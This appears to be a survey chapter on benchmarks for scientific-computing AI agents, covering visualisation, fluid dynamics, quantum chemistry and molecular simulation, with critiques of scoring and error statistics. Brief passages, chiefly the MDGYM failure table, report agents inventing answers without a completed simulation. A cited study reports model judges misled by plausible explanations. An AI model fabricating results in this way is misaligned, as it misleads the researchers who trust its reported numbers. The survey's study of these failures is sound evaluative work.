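ParaView-MCP with GPT-5.2, in the last row of the table, had an unusual pattern of results: a pass@1 of 0.236, a pass@3 of 0.292 and a pass^3 of 0.188. It passed nine of the 48 tasks on all three attempts, five on one or two attempts, and 34 on none. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, a single-run rate of 23.6% would have given about 27 tasks with at least one pass, rather than 14, and probably none with three.

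The same agent and base model behaved very differently when identifying objects. It passed a higher share of single runs, 35.8%, but it passed only one of the 27 tasks in all three runs and 20 in at least one. These figures are almost exactly what would be expected if the tasks were equally hard, each with a 35.8% chance of a pass on every run (1 − 0.642³ = 0.74, or 20 tasks, passed at least once, and 0.358³ = 0.05, or about one task, passed every time).

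Extra attempts therefore help little in the ParaView suite, but they help a lot in the object-identification suite if someone can recognise the right answer. Three attempts are too few to show that an agent will always fail or always succeed at a task, but the difference between the two suites is too large to be explained by the small number of attempts.

### Specialised, screen-operating and general coding agents

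In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents ten times each on 15 of the ParaView tasks. Six of the agents form three pairs, each with one agent using GPT-5.2 and one using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the average score out of 100, with the completion rate in brackets.

| Type of agent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
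|---|---|---|
| General coding agent | Codex: 69.0 (100%) | Claude Code: 66.4 (96%) |
| Specialised ParaView agent | ChatVis: 37.3 (45%) | ParaView-MCP: 30.5 (51%) |
| Agent that operates the screen | UFO: 15.7 (27%) | Open Interpreter: 14.0 (28%) |

The order is the same in both columns, so the base model can't explain it. But the agents also differ in their tools, planning and memory, and Vonderhorst and colleagues warn against crediting any single feature. The general coding agents used many more tokens (short pieces of text). Codex read about 775,000 per task, compared with about 8,000 for ChatVis.

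The researchers then split each task into five steps and let the screen-operating agents start every step from a correct state. UFO passed 64% of the steps and Open Interpreter 61%. Vonderhorst and colleagues concluded that these agents can operate the screen and mainly struggle to plan a long sequence. Their figures support the simpler explanation that the agents often fail at individual steps, since they failed more than a third even when no earlier mistake could affect the result. An agent that gets each step right 64% of the time gets all five right in only 11% of tasks (0.64⁵), even if its planning is perfect.

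Letta, an agent that can keep records of its earlier attempts, scored 30.8 in this test with its memory switched on and 19.1 without it. But Vonderhorst and colleagues note that such an agent may settle on a script that runs but draws the wrong thing, because it treats a run without errors as a success.

### Written skills

Many of the coding agents' failures came from not knowing the software. Codex, for example, saved a screenshot of the whole window of napari, a program for biological images, instead of just the image. Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SciVisAgentSkills*, tried to prevent such errors with skills, documents of instructions and sample code that an agent reads when it needs them. They wrote one skill each for ParaView, napari, the molecule viewer VMD and the topology program TTK. Each skill specifies the software version, condenses the manual, and warns about mistakes they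 had seen agents make. They kept the benchmark's answers and marking goals out of the skills.

| Suite | Claude Code, without and with skills | Codex, without and with skills |
|---|---|---|
| ParaView | 62.6 → 73.9 | 60.2 → 66.7 |
| Molecules | 61.5 → 64.3 | 62.3 → 73.1 |
| Biological images | 52.8 → 59.0 | 41.9 → 55.0 |
| Topology | 45.2 → 73.6 | 76.4 → 83.7 |
| Identifying objects | 41.5 → 69.1 | 43.3 → 47.8 |

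All ten averages rose, though some by less than the usual variation between runs. Codex completed fewer of the object tasks with the skill (80%) than without it (93%).

Claude Code scored 11 points higher on the ParaView suite with the skill, but part of that gain may come from efficiency rather than better pictures. It wrote about three-quarters less text with the skill, and the benchmark rewards efficiency. The measures of similarity to the expert's pictures barely changed.

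Results from single runs suggest how much the points not awarded for pictures can matter. SciVisAgentBench (2026) reports that one run of Claude Code earned 1,185 of the 1,670 points available for pictures and 1,823 of 2,430 points overall. A run of Codex earned almost as many picture points, 1,151, but only 1,558 points overall. Non-picture points accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the two totals. The similarity measures are also limited, since they produced valid values for only 19 of the 48 tasks in the Codex run.

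### How far a model can judge a picture

More than two-thirds of the points in those reports depend on how a model marks a picture. To test this marking, Ai and colleagues asked 12 visualisation experts to mark agents' pictures for 21 tasks, using the same goals and reference pictures as the models. Claude Opus 4.6's marks had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' average, out of a maximum of 1, and differed from it by about 1.5 points out of 10. That is precise enough to tell a good streamline plot from a missing one, but not to rank two agents on a single picture.

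The researchers had first removed two experts whose marks differed from the rest, which may make the comparison look better than it should. Three models also agreed with one another more closely than the experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because models can miss the same things. Models and experts agreed most on easily visible features, such as whether an object had the right colour, and less on overall quality.

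Both the experts and the models saw only pictures. If an agent draws an isosurface at a value of 140 when the user asked for 157, the two surfaces may look almost the same. *An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* (2025) therefore recommends checking the settings inside the visualisation program as well. The paper also reports a test in which an agent using ParaView-MCP and GPT-5 had to draw a scanned tree with a brown pot, silver branches and golden leaves. All ten runs completed the task, but the best one earned only 27 of 40 points.

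A model judging an agent's answer may be easier to fool if it also sees the agent's explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that 14 models rejected wrong answers about charts, medical scans and other images roughly 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

In *NL2SciVis*, Mathai, Han and colleagues (2026) gave four models 15 single ParaView operations, ran each one 30 times, and scored the results without judging pictures. For the isosurface at 157, a program opens ParaView's saved settings and checks that a contour exists, uses the right field, and has a value within 5% of the one requested. Four of the operations require numerical answers: an average, a minimum and maximum, a surface area, and the value at a point.

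| Model | All 15 operations | The four that report numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 14% |

Across all their experiments, which included other prompts and code templates, Mathai and colleagues counted 5,177 failures in more than 14,000 runs. About 92% of the failures occurred while the code was running, and 6% were wrong results from code that ran to completion. The models had one attempt and could not respond to errors, so an agent that reads error messages would probably repair many of these failures. The silent errors were rare, but the test covered only simple operations on one small artificial data set. A longer task has more steps where silent errors can occur, such as the choice of time window, which the test did not cover.

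### Numbers that others can recompute

In UrbanWind-AgentBench, Qu and colleagues tested whether the numbers agents report can be traced back to the raw output. The benchmark has 200 tasks about wind around buildings, and 79 involve more than one simulation. In one task, the agent must run three simulations that differ only in the roughness of the ground, then report how strongly the wind depends on it. If the agent also changed the incoming wind speed in one simulation, the comparison would be invalid even though all three had finished.

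Each task is worth 100 points, 60 for structure and 40 for numbers. The structural points are the same for every task, but the numerical points vary. The table gives the numerical points for one task about the wind entering the simulated region.

| Part | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15 | All required files are present |
| | 10 | A program can read them |
| | 15 | Records connect the commands, logs and results |
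| | 10 | The raw solver output is included |
| | 5 | Reported numbers point to raw files |
| | 5 | A note gives the conclusion, the evidence and the conditions under which it applies |
| Numbers | 12 | The raw samples follow the required wind profile |
| | 8 | The reported arrays match the raw samples |
| | 5 | A program can recompute the main number |
| | 15 | The result agrees with a hidden reference |

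Qu and colleagues evaluated agents on the 30 tasks for which they had built references. Their plain agent ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a loop of thinking, running a command and reading the output, for at most 150 steps. It scored at least 60 on 28 tasks, including exactly 60 on 22, and never scored 100. It earned numerical credit on only six tasks, all among the 16 that simulate flow around buildings, and on none of the 13 about incoming wind and other boundary conditions.

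The agent could run the structural checks itself before submitting, which probably explains much of its success on that part. It could not run the numerical checks in advance, and the reference values stayed hidden until it finished.

The figure of six out of 30 is not an accuracy rate, because scores also depend on what the agent reports. In a task that compares air flow with and without heating, the agent solved all three cases but omitted the first case's raw velocities from its list of evidence. The scoring program could not recompute the main number, so the task scored 60 even though the simulations may have been correct. An agent can also earn credit for a wrong result, since 25 of the 40 numerical points in the task in the table do not require agreement with the reference.

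The wind-rotation task illustrates how a small omission can break the link to the raw data. The agent has to convert velocities and other quantities between compass directions and the axes of the simulation. For two axes at an angle θ to the original ones, the horizontal velocity components u and v become

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ

v′ = −u sin θ + v cos θ.

The solver recorded three velocity components at 52 probes and 20 times, for a total of 3,120 values. WindPilot, a version of the agent to which Qu and colleagues added checks, at first prepared an array of only 52 × 3 = 156 values, with no time axis. A program could still read the file, and each number could have been a correct value for some moment or an average over some period. But nobody could tell which from the array alone, or use it to calculate the gusts or a different average.

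WindPilot's automatic check compared the two shapes and reported the mismatch. The agent then exported the array again from samples it already had, without repeating the simulation. With its checks, WindPilot earned numerical credit on 17 of the 30 tasks. On the wind-rotation task, the plain agent used all 150 steps, gave the case inconsistent names, left out evidence from the solver, and scored 30.

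Unlike the repeated runs in SciVisAgentBench, these results can't separate tasks the plain agent always fails from those it failed by bad luck, because it ran each task only once. Qu and colleagues chose 30 tasks with references, all of them in OpenFOAM, and left 170 others untested, so the tasks are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, six successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 8% to 39%. Qu and colleagues also used a single base model. As with EasyFoam, the benchmark's developers built the agent that did best on it.

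## Tests of high-fidelity results

A number can match its raw data exactly and still be wrong because the calculation left out too much of the physics. High-fidelity calculations include more of the physics, so engineers and chemists expect them to be more accurate, but they also require more computation.

The main choice in a fluid dynamics simulation is how much of the turbulence to compute. The common approach that needs the least computation solves for the average flow and uses a turbulence model to approximate the effect of all the eddies. Large-eddy simulation follows the large eddies as they move and models only the small ones. Direct numerical simulation resolves every eddy. The computation it needs rises roughly with the cube of the flow speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times as much.

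In quantum chemistry, DFT takes less computing time than coupled-cluster methods, which start from one arrangement of the electrons in their orbitals and add corrections for groups of electrons that move to other orbitals together. The computing time for CCSD(T), the best-known of these methods, rises with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long. Even CCSD(T) can fail when several arrangements matter about equally, as when a bond breaks. According to Lee and Rondinelli, standard DFT fails systematically when this effect is strong, as it can be in excited states, some metal complexes and molecules with two unpaired electrons. Multireference methods handle such cases by starting from several arrangements at once.

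A more expensive method can still give a bad answer, as Crucible's CCSD(T) calculations with an unsuitable basis set showed.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a program has solved its equations accurately. Validation means checking that those equations describe reality, usually by comparing the result with a measurement.

The standard way to verify a flow simulation is to repeat it on finer meshes. Suppose an engineer computes the drag coefficient of the pipe on three meshes, halving the width of the cells each time:

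| Cell width at the pipe | Drag coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 1.320 | |
| 2 mm | 1.240 | −0.080 |
| 1 mm | 1.220 | −0.020 |

The second change is a quarter of the first. If the error shrinks with some power p of the cell width, then

p = ln(0.080 / 0.020) / ln 2 = 2,

and the estimated value for infinitely small cells is

1.220 − 0.020 / (2² − 1) = 1.213.

The finest mesh is therefore off by about 0.5%. The engineer needed at least three meshes to see whether the changes were shrinking. If the third mesh had given 1.160, the second change would have been as large as the first, and the engineer would have had no basis for an estimate.

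If a wind tunnel gives 1.10, the estimate of 1.213 is 10% too high, and a finer mesh will not fix that. The turbulence model may be unsuitable, or the boundary conditions may differ from those in the tunnel. A wrong reference area would also make the values converge to the wrong number.

*FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of structural mechanics code, lists other checks that engineers use, such as whether forces balance, whether a symmetric problem has a symmetric solution, and whether energy is conserved.

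A run can also look finished before it is. *CFD Forge* describes a simulation of turbulent flow around a cube in which the solver completed and the average drag settled, but the sideways forces on the cube were still swinging more and more widely. Checking only the drag would have missed that the flow had not reached a steady pattern.

In another case from *CFD Forge*, a user asked whether the result for supersonic flow over a step depended on the mesh. The language model refined the mesh and proposed accepting the result after both solutions passed their checks. Fixed code overrode the proposal and recorded the outcome as inconclusive, because nobody had defined how much change between meshes was acceptable.

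### Convergence tests on programs written by language models

CFDCodeBench, the programming part of CFDLLMBench, tests for convergence directly. Each of its 24 tasks gives a model the equations, boundary conditions and starting state of a one- or two-dimensional problem, and the model writes a Python program to solve it. Somasekharan and colleagues count a program as successful only if it runs, its error is at most 10% by the formula used in FoamBench, and the error falls when they refine both the mesh and the time step.

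The best model passed about 14% of the tasks, although most of the closed models wrote programs that ran in over 60% of cases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer in a single attempt without running their code.

The convergence test can also penalise good programs. Some reference solutions come from expert-written programs and contain errors of their own. As a model's solution becomes more exact, it may move slightly away from such a reference and fail the test.

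Newer models do far better on the same problems. *CAE-Bench* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted all 24 problems for agents that could run and revise their code for 30 to 120 minutes. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, earned full marks on every problem. Full marks required a typical error of at most 5%, compared with about 32% under the older formula. But the new scoring omits the convergence test, so it does not show how many of these programs would pass the original benchmark.

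Zhou and colleagues also set 56 tasks in which one program must solve many versions of a problem. One heat-conduction task has 32 versions with different shapes, materials and boundary conditions. The agent sees the input for at most a few versions, with random numbers in place of the answers, and cannot change its program once scoring begins. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, averaged 42.5 out of 100 on the hidden versions. Most zero scores came from programs that ran and returned correctly formatted output with errors of at least 10%.

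This gap matters to engineers who want to reuse a program. An agent can adjust its method until it solves one problem well, but the method may still fail with another material or boundary condition.

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) adds a limit on computing time. Its 645 problems require writing programs with professional software libraries. A program passes if its error is at most ten times that of a baseline program (or a tiny fixed minimum) and it takes at most three times as long. With a single attempt and no feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the highest score, passing 54.1% of the problems with the main library. With a second library, 40.2% of its programs ran but were too inaccurate. With a third, 35.1% were accurate but too slow. These two kinds of failure made up a larger share of stronger models' failures, while weaker models mostly wrote programs that didn't run.

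*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 tasks in structural mechanics. A program passed if its output matched a reference on every test input. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 87.1% of attempts without running its code. Claude Opus 5, which could run and revise its code, solved 96.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but 77.1% in all three (pass^3).

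In these tests, agents with tools checked their own programs before submitting them. Hamdi and colleagues had language models classify 249 wrong submissions. In 70.3% of them, the agent had relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can pass. In 28.5%, the agent's tests contained the same error as its program.

According to the review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), most benchmarks still assess accuracy, convergence and efficiency separately. No published test has applied CFDCodeBench's full set of checks to the newest models.

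### FlamePilot and the reference meshes

FlamePilot, the combustion agent from Peking University, attempted FoamBench's 16 advanced cases. Xiao and colleagues compared it with the best earlier results, which came from Foam-Agent:

| | Foam-Agent | FlamePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 10 (62.5%) | 16 (100%) |
| Succeeded | 4 (25.0%) | 7 (43.8%) |

The improvement in completion is convincing because FlamePilot finished all six cases that Foam-Agent did not. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that finished each case, this would happen only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). FlamePilot's three additional successes, however, could easily be due to chance. Its average accuracy score implies that, of its nine finished simulations that were not successes, one earned half a point and eight earned nothing. Half of all its finished simulations therefore had errors above 30% by FoamBench's formula.

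Xiao and colleagues blame much of this on FoamBench's point-by-point scoring, which can reject plausible solutions. They inspected the results by hand and judged the flows physically plausible. They also claim that some of FlamePilot's meshes for complex shapes were better than the reference meshes.

That may well be true, since the reference is only another simulation. But the agent's developers made this judgement themselves, and a plausible flow can still have the wrong drag. Xiao and colleagues do not report a three-mesh study, which could settle the question. If refining both meshes moved the reference result towards FlamePilot's, the agent's original mesh was probably the better one.

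Their combustion example did compare the simulation with measurements. After the researcher and the agent adjusted the simulation, it agreed with the experiment about as well as earlier published simulations did. This is calibration, because they already had the measurements when they adjusted the model. To validate the adjusted model, they would need to predict a flame that they had not used to tune it.

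### Multireference calculations

Lee and Rondinelli tested whether an agent could run multireference calculations, which normally depend on expert judgement. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5 and the quantum-chemistry program ORCA, had to calculate 558 excitation energies for 84 molecules. Each is the energy needed to raise a molecule to a higher electronic state while its atoms stay in place.

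The hardest decision is the active space, the set of electrons and orbitals for which the program considers every possible arrangement. The calculation misses important arrangements if this set is too small and becomes impossible if it is too large. With equal numbers of electrons of each spin, 6 electrons in 6 orbitals have 400 arrangements, 12 in 12 have about 854,000, and 16 in 16 have about 166 million.

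The agent chose active spaces by looking for similar molecules in a database of published calculations. Organic molecules counted as similar if they had the same functional group and the same pattern of alternating bonds. All but four molecules had a suitable precedent. The agent also chose how many electronic states to optimise together, since the orbitals that suit one state may not suit another. Lee and Rondinelli told it to ignore any prior information about the source of the reference energies, though nobody can be sure that a model has followed such an instruction.

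The test had three levels of help. At the first, the agent had only the manual and the database. At the second, it also had a list of expert decision rules. At the third, it had the published settings for every calculation.

The agent applies the decision rules in order of priority. It first deals with jobs that failed on the computer cluster, then with a starting calculation that did not converge, and then with a multireference calculation that did not converge. Possible remedies include a better initial guess, a different active space and a different set of states. Later rules cover calculations that converged to the wrong state or left out important orbitals. If a failure recurs, the agent must assume that its last fix was wrong and try a different one, up to eight attempts. The agent may overrule any rule if it gives a reason it can check against the output.

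The table shows how many reference energies the researchers could match with certainty to one of the agent's results. The average error, in electronvolts, is in brackets.

| Type of excitation | Reference energies | No rules | Expert rules | Published settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One electron moves | 356 | 124 (0.384) | 165 (0.332) | 266 (0.023) |
| Two electrons move | 30 | 0 | 14 (0.488) | 19 (0.019) |
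| An electron moves to a very diffuse orbital | 124 | 6 (0.116) | 57 (0.308) | 61 (0.021) |
| Molecules with a transition metal | 48 | 9 (0.393) | 10 (0.429) | 32 (0.037) |
| All | 558 | 139 (0.373) | 246 (0.339) | 378 (0.023) |

The expert rules raised coverage from 24.9% to 44.1%. Nearly half of the gain came from excitations to diffuse orbitals, and one rule gives instructions for finding the orbitals needed for these. The agent also ran 576 calculations with the rules, compared with 131 without them, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

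The rules did not make individual energies more accurate. For the 109 energies that the agent found both with and without the rules, the average error was 0.268 electronvolts with the rules and 0.242 without. The overall average error was lower with the rules because the agent found a different mix of energies.

An error of 0.34 electronvolts would move a predicted absorption from 500 nanometres to about 440, a clearly different colour. However, the reference energies are calculations of the same type, so the test measures agreement with experts' calculations. Some of the disagreement may come from active spaces that another expert would consider reasonable.

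With the published settings, the average error fell to 0.023 electronvolts. Much of the remaining error arose because ORCA and the program used for the reference energies weight electronic states differently. The agent's instructions mentioned this difference, but the agent overlooked it for 56 states, which had an average error of 0.045 electronvolts. The error was 0.008 electronvolts for 22 states where the agent corrected the weights.

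In this part of the test, the agent reproduced 42% of the published set-ups on its first attempt and 77% within eight attempts. By retrying, it therefore reproduced about 60% of the set-ups it had failed at first.

Lee and Rondinelli conclude that current agents can carry out and reproduce complex multireference calculations on their own, and that the main remaining limits are efficiency and search strategy. The third level of the test supports this well. The agent ran specialist software, repaired many failed calculations without human help, and, when it finished, produced energies very close to the published ones. This ability could already be useful for checking published work.

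The evidence is weaker for new molecules. Even with the expert rules, more than half of the energies were missing or uncertain. The researchers also used the reference data to decide which results to count, and a chemist studying a new molecule would have no such data.

### Reproducing published results

In the AutoMat benchmark, the best agent reproduced just over half of the 85 published claims. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, break the results down by how much material the agents received:

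- When agents had to rebuild the procedure mainly from the paper, every agent except Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero.
- When they also had essential code, trained models or data, the five agents succeeded on 37% to 71% of claims.
- When they had the finished output and only needed to analyse it, they succeeded on 36% to 45%.

The claims differ between these groups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra material. A further test, which involved no calculations, suggests that the difficulty lies in recovering the settings needed to run them. The system often failed to do this, though it usually understood the claim and the expected result.

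The most common failure was an incomplete procedure, which affected 41% to 66% of runs, depending on the agent. In a less obvious failure, one agent matched the published number almost exactly but calculated it on a different subset of the data, so it had not tested the paper's conclusion.

AutoMat's AI evaluator scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as success. On 40 attempts that experts also scored, 80% of its scores were within one point of theirs. A one-point difference can turn a failure into a success, so the exact rates are uncertain. The original researchers helped Huang and colleagues prepare the tasks, so the claims are probably reproducible. But the agents did not receive all of the researchers' guidance, so some failures may reflect gaps in the papers.

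Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, measured such gaps with Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The model read 57 studies of single-layer materials made of five-sided rings of atoms. It looked for every setting needed to restart the calculations, such as the density functional and the convergence thresholds. Fixed code discarded any finding without a matching quotation from the study.

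By this count, only 19 of the 57 studies (33%) reported every required setting. But in a sample that Sharma checked by hand, the model found only 67.3% of the reported settings, and only 37% of those it marked as missing were actually missing. It recorded 21% of all the studies as not naming their software, yet every paper in the sample named it. The model's omission rates for individual settings are therefore upper limits on the true rates.

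The total of 19 may be closer to the truth. Sharma and the model disagreed about whether the list of settings was complete for five of 25 papers, but the disagreements mostly cancelled out, so their totals differed by one. The audit also did not cover supplementary files, where journals often put technical details. This may explain why 59% of preprints passed, compared with 22% of journal articles.

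Sharma then recalculated some of the materials. In eight comparisons from four papers, the size of the repeating unit differed from the published value by an average of 2.3%, and six were within 2%. This is encouraging, but each calculation started from the published dimensions, and the average leaves out structures that changed shape during the calculation. The language model also contributed little at this stage. Fixed code corrected its settings in all 17 calls, and the model chose the same option every time it had to improve convergence.

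### Details that no agent can recover

Even a paper that states every setting may not be reproducible. According to Sharma, authors almost never publish the final coordinates of the atoms. An agent therefore has to guess a starting structure, and its calculation may settle into a different arrangement from the one in the paper. A better language model cannot recover unpublished coordinates.

Other missing details make a stated setting ambiguous. A cutoff of "40 Ry", for example, can refer to the waves that represent the electrons or to a grid in space, depending on the program. If the paper does not name the program, the agent has to guess which one is meant.

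If a paper omits three settings and each has three plausible values, an agent has to guess among 27 possible calculations. It could run all 27 and report the result closest to the published number, but several combinations might give nearly the same value. A match would then show that the number can be obtained, but not that the agent used the paper's method or that the method was sound.

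## What agents' records show about their errors

A final score doesn't explain why an agent failed, so researchers study the record of the run, which contains the agent's commands, the output of its tools and any reasoning it wrote down. Sometimes the record shows that the test was partly at fault. In *OSWorld-Science*, 22 chemistry tasks named a drawing program that was missing from the agents' computer. The program appears in the records of 76 of the 145 runs on those tasks that ended without an answer. *OSWorld-Science* still counted these runs as failures because an agent could write the answer file without the program.

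### Failed molecular simulations

*MDGYM* contains 200 tasks for LAMMPS and GROMACS, two widely used molecular-dynamics programs. Easy tasks involve quantities that need little further analysis, such as the average temperature. Medium tasks need more analysis, such as counting each atom's neighbours. Hard tasks require either a special procedure, such as stretching a material, or fitting a curve to the results. An agent solves a task only if every number it reports is within 5% of a reference value or within the statistical uncertainty, whichever margin is larger.

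The researchers tested four models in three general coding agents. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenHands agent, solved 69% of the easy tasks and 30% each of the medium and hard ones. Five students who work with such simulations ran 50 of them independently, and all 95 of their numbers matched the references. The students may have had more time than the agents, but their results show that the task descriptions contain enough information.

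A program then sorted the failed runs by fixed rules. A run can belong to several categories.

| Share of failed runs with this fault | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 30% | 43% | 30% | 59% |
| Gave up early | 15% | 4% | 25% | 18% |
| Wrong simulation, no error message | 18% | 31% | 4% | 1% |
| Right simulation, wrong analysis | 3% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
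| Invented answer | 1% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Misunderstood the computer set-up | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3% |

An answer counts as invented if the agent produced an answer file without a completed simulation to support it. To separate wrong simulations from wrong analysis, the researchers ran their own analysis script on the agent's output. If the script produced the right number, the error was in the agent's analysis; otherwise, it was in the simulation.

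The rule for syntax errors is cruder. It searches the output of failed commands for phrases such as "invalid" or "fatal error". GROMACS also prints "fatal error" when two files give different numbers of atoms, which is not a syntax error. A language model that classified the error messages one by one gave a more useful breakdown. In LAMMPS, 28% of the errors came from commands or expressions that the program could not interpret. Another 47% came from commands that were each valid but together made an incomplete or inconsistent simulation. A second language model reclassified 250 messages and put about 4% of them in a different category.

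One of the researchers also labelled 250 failed runs by hand, and every label matched the one given by the fixed rules. This is good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly, but weaker evidence that the rules identify the cause of a failure, because an agent may fix a syntax error and fail later for another reason. For Claude Opus 4.8, the shares in the table add up to 67%, so at least a third of its failures fit no category. Many of these runs probably ran out of time, which the rules do not count as giving up.

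Wrong simulations made up a much larger share of failures for the two stronger models than for the two weaker ones. The weaker models often failed before they had a simulation to get wrong, so the difference doesn't mean that the stronger models know less physics. Early failures also hide mistakes in analysis. Only 2% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures counted as wrong analysis, but when the researchers gave it correct simulation output for 50 tasks, it still got 28% of them wrong. Fixing such an agent's early errors would therefore expose some of its later ones.

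### Runs that end without an answer

*OSWorld-Science* analyzes 1,530 runs by 12 models and sorts them by the state of the final answer file. 402 runs earned full marks. Of the 1,100 failures that the researchers could attribute to the agents and classify, 667 left no answer, 400 left a wrong answer, and 33 left an invalid file. Most of the runs without an answer had run out of steps or time.

Of the 168 OpenFOAM runs, 91 failed: 66 gave no answer, 17 gave a wrong answer and 8 produced an invalid file. A benchmark that reports only a pass rate would count all 91 the same way, although an engineer can easily notice a missing answer and may never notice a wrong one.

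The mix of failures depends on the model. Across all the software, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave no answer in 1% to 25% of their runs, while the five models that most often gave no answer did so in 60% to 78%. These results and the simulation failures in *MDGYM* both suggest that undetected errors make up a larger share of failures as models improve.

### Ignored evidence

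In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied how agents use evidence as they work toward an answer. They ran three models more than 25,000 times in eight environments. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

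Agents did well on simulations with detailed guidance. On the hardest versions of the ion and spectra tasks, the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%. The chance of solving such a task in all of four to six attempts was below 5%.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the records of 626 runs into graphs of the agents' reasoning. It first labelled hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements, then linked any two that the text connected. Evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to a later judgement or hypothesis, and a hypothesis counted as untested if it had no link to a test. By this method, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs, left a hypothesis untested in 53%, and revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26%.

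The 68% is less alarming than it sounds because it is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* notes. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files. If an agent did not use 5% of its outputs, a run with 20 outputs would have a 64% chance of including at least one unused output (1 − 0.95²⁰). The instructions also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to leave out a link when it was unsure, and a missing link can make evidence look ignored.

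Higher rates of ignored evidence also went with better performance. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on tasks with a known procedure, where they did best, and in 60% of runs on hypothesis-driven tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. It also made more tool calls, so it had more outputs to ignore. The measure probably reflects the length of a run as well as the quality of the reasoning.

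The 26% is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and because Ríos-García and colleagues did not graph any human scientists' work for comparison.

### Experts who agree by accepting almost everything

Three experts checked the labels and links for 25 of the runs. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the language model 95.7% of the time. But they accepted nearly every label, so they would have agreed often even if they had rejected labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

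κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts averaged 0.067. The figures for one pair show why. Of 433 links, one expert rejected 56 and the other rejected only one, which was not among the 56.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all verdicts are the same, so Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.853. Most of the labels may well be right, but the experts did not show that they could agree on which ones were wrong. Because they reviewed labels the model had already assigned, they may also have been more inclined to accept them.

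### Whether a better scaffold could help

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that improving scaffolds alone cannot fix these faults and that developers need to train models to reason scientifically. In their statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

These shares depend on what the researchers compared. The three models differ widely in ability, but the two scaffolds are very similar. One is the loop of thoughts and actions that ChemCrow used, and the other passes tool calls in a structured format. Neither has a planner, a library of examples or a reviewer. The paper acknowledges that its scores show what minimal scaffolds can achieve. Scaffolds can fix some of the faults it attributes to models. In 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, at least one reply was malformed, for example because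 a tool's input was not valid code. The researchers deliberately added no software to catch and repair such replies.

The graphs cover only runs with the first scaffold, so they cannot be used to compare scaffolds. But two experts labelled 773 runs by hand and, for most kinds of behaviour, found larger differences between models than between scaffolds. This supports the narrower claim that changing from one simple scaffold to another makes little difference.

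The best evidence for the broader claim comes from an experiment in which agents started with steps copied from an earlier successful run. On tasks that involved training a statistical model to predict the properties of materials, one or two copied steps were enough to raise the success rate. On the ion and spectra tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, so a good start did not teach them how to continue. The study did not test scaffolds that check an agent's new steps, for instance by rejecting any structure whose predicted spectrum contradicts the measured one. The checks in WindPilot, the urban-wind agent, nearly tripled the number of tasks that earned numerical credit.

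The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science News that systems based on language models cannot think events through as people do, which is a broader claim than the study makes. The study tested only three models in two simple scaffolds, so its results cannot establish such a general limit, and newer models have since replaced all three at the frontier. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, who co-wrote the study, thinks agents are best suited to well-defined tasks for now but expects that understanding their limits will help developers improve them.

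### Missing knowledge, missing checks and ignored results

An agent may lack the knowledge to do a step correctly, which lowers p, the chance of getting a step right in the probability model of a chain of steps. It may fail to check its work, which lowers d, the chance of noticing an error, or check it and ignore the result, which lowers r, the chance of repairing the error.

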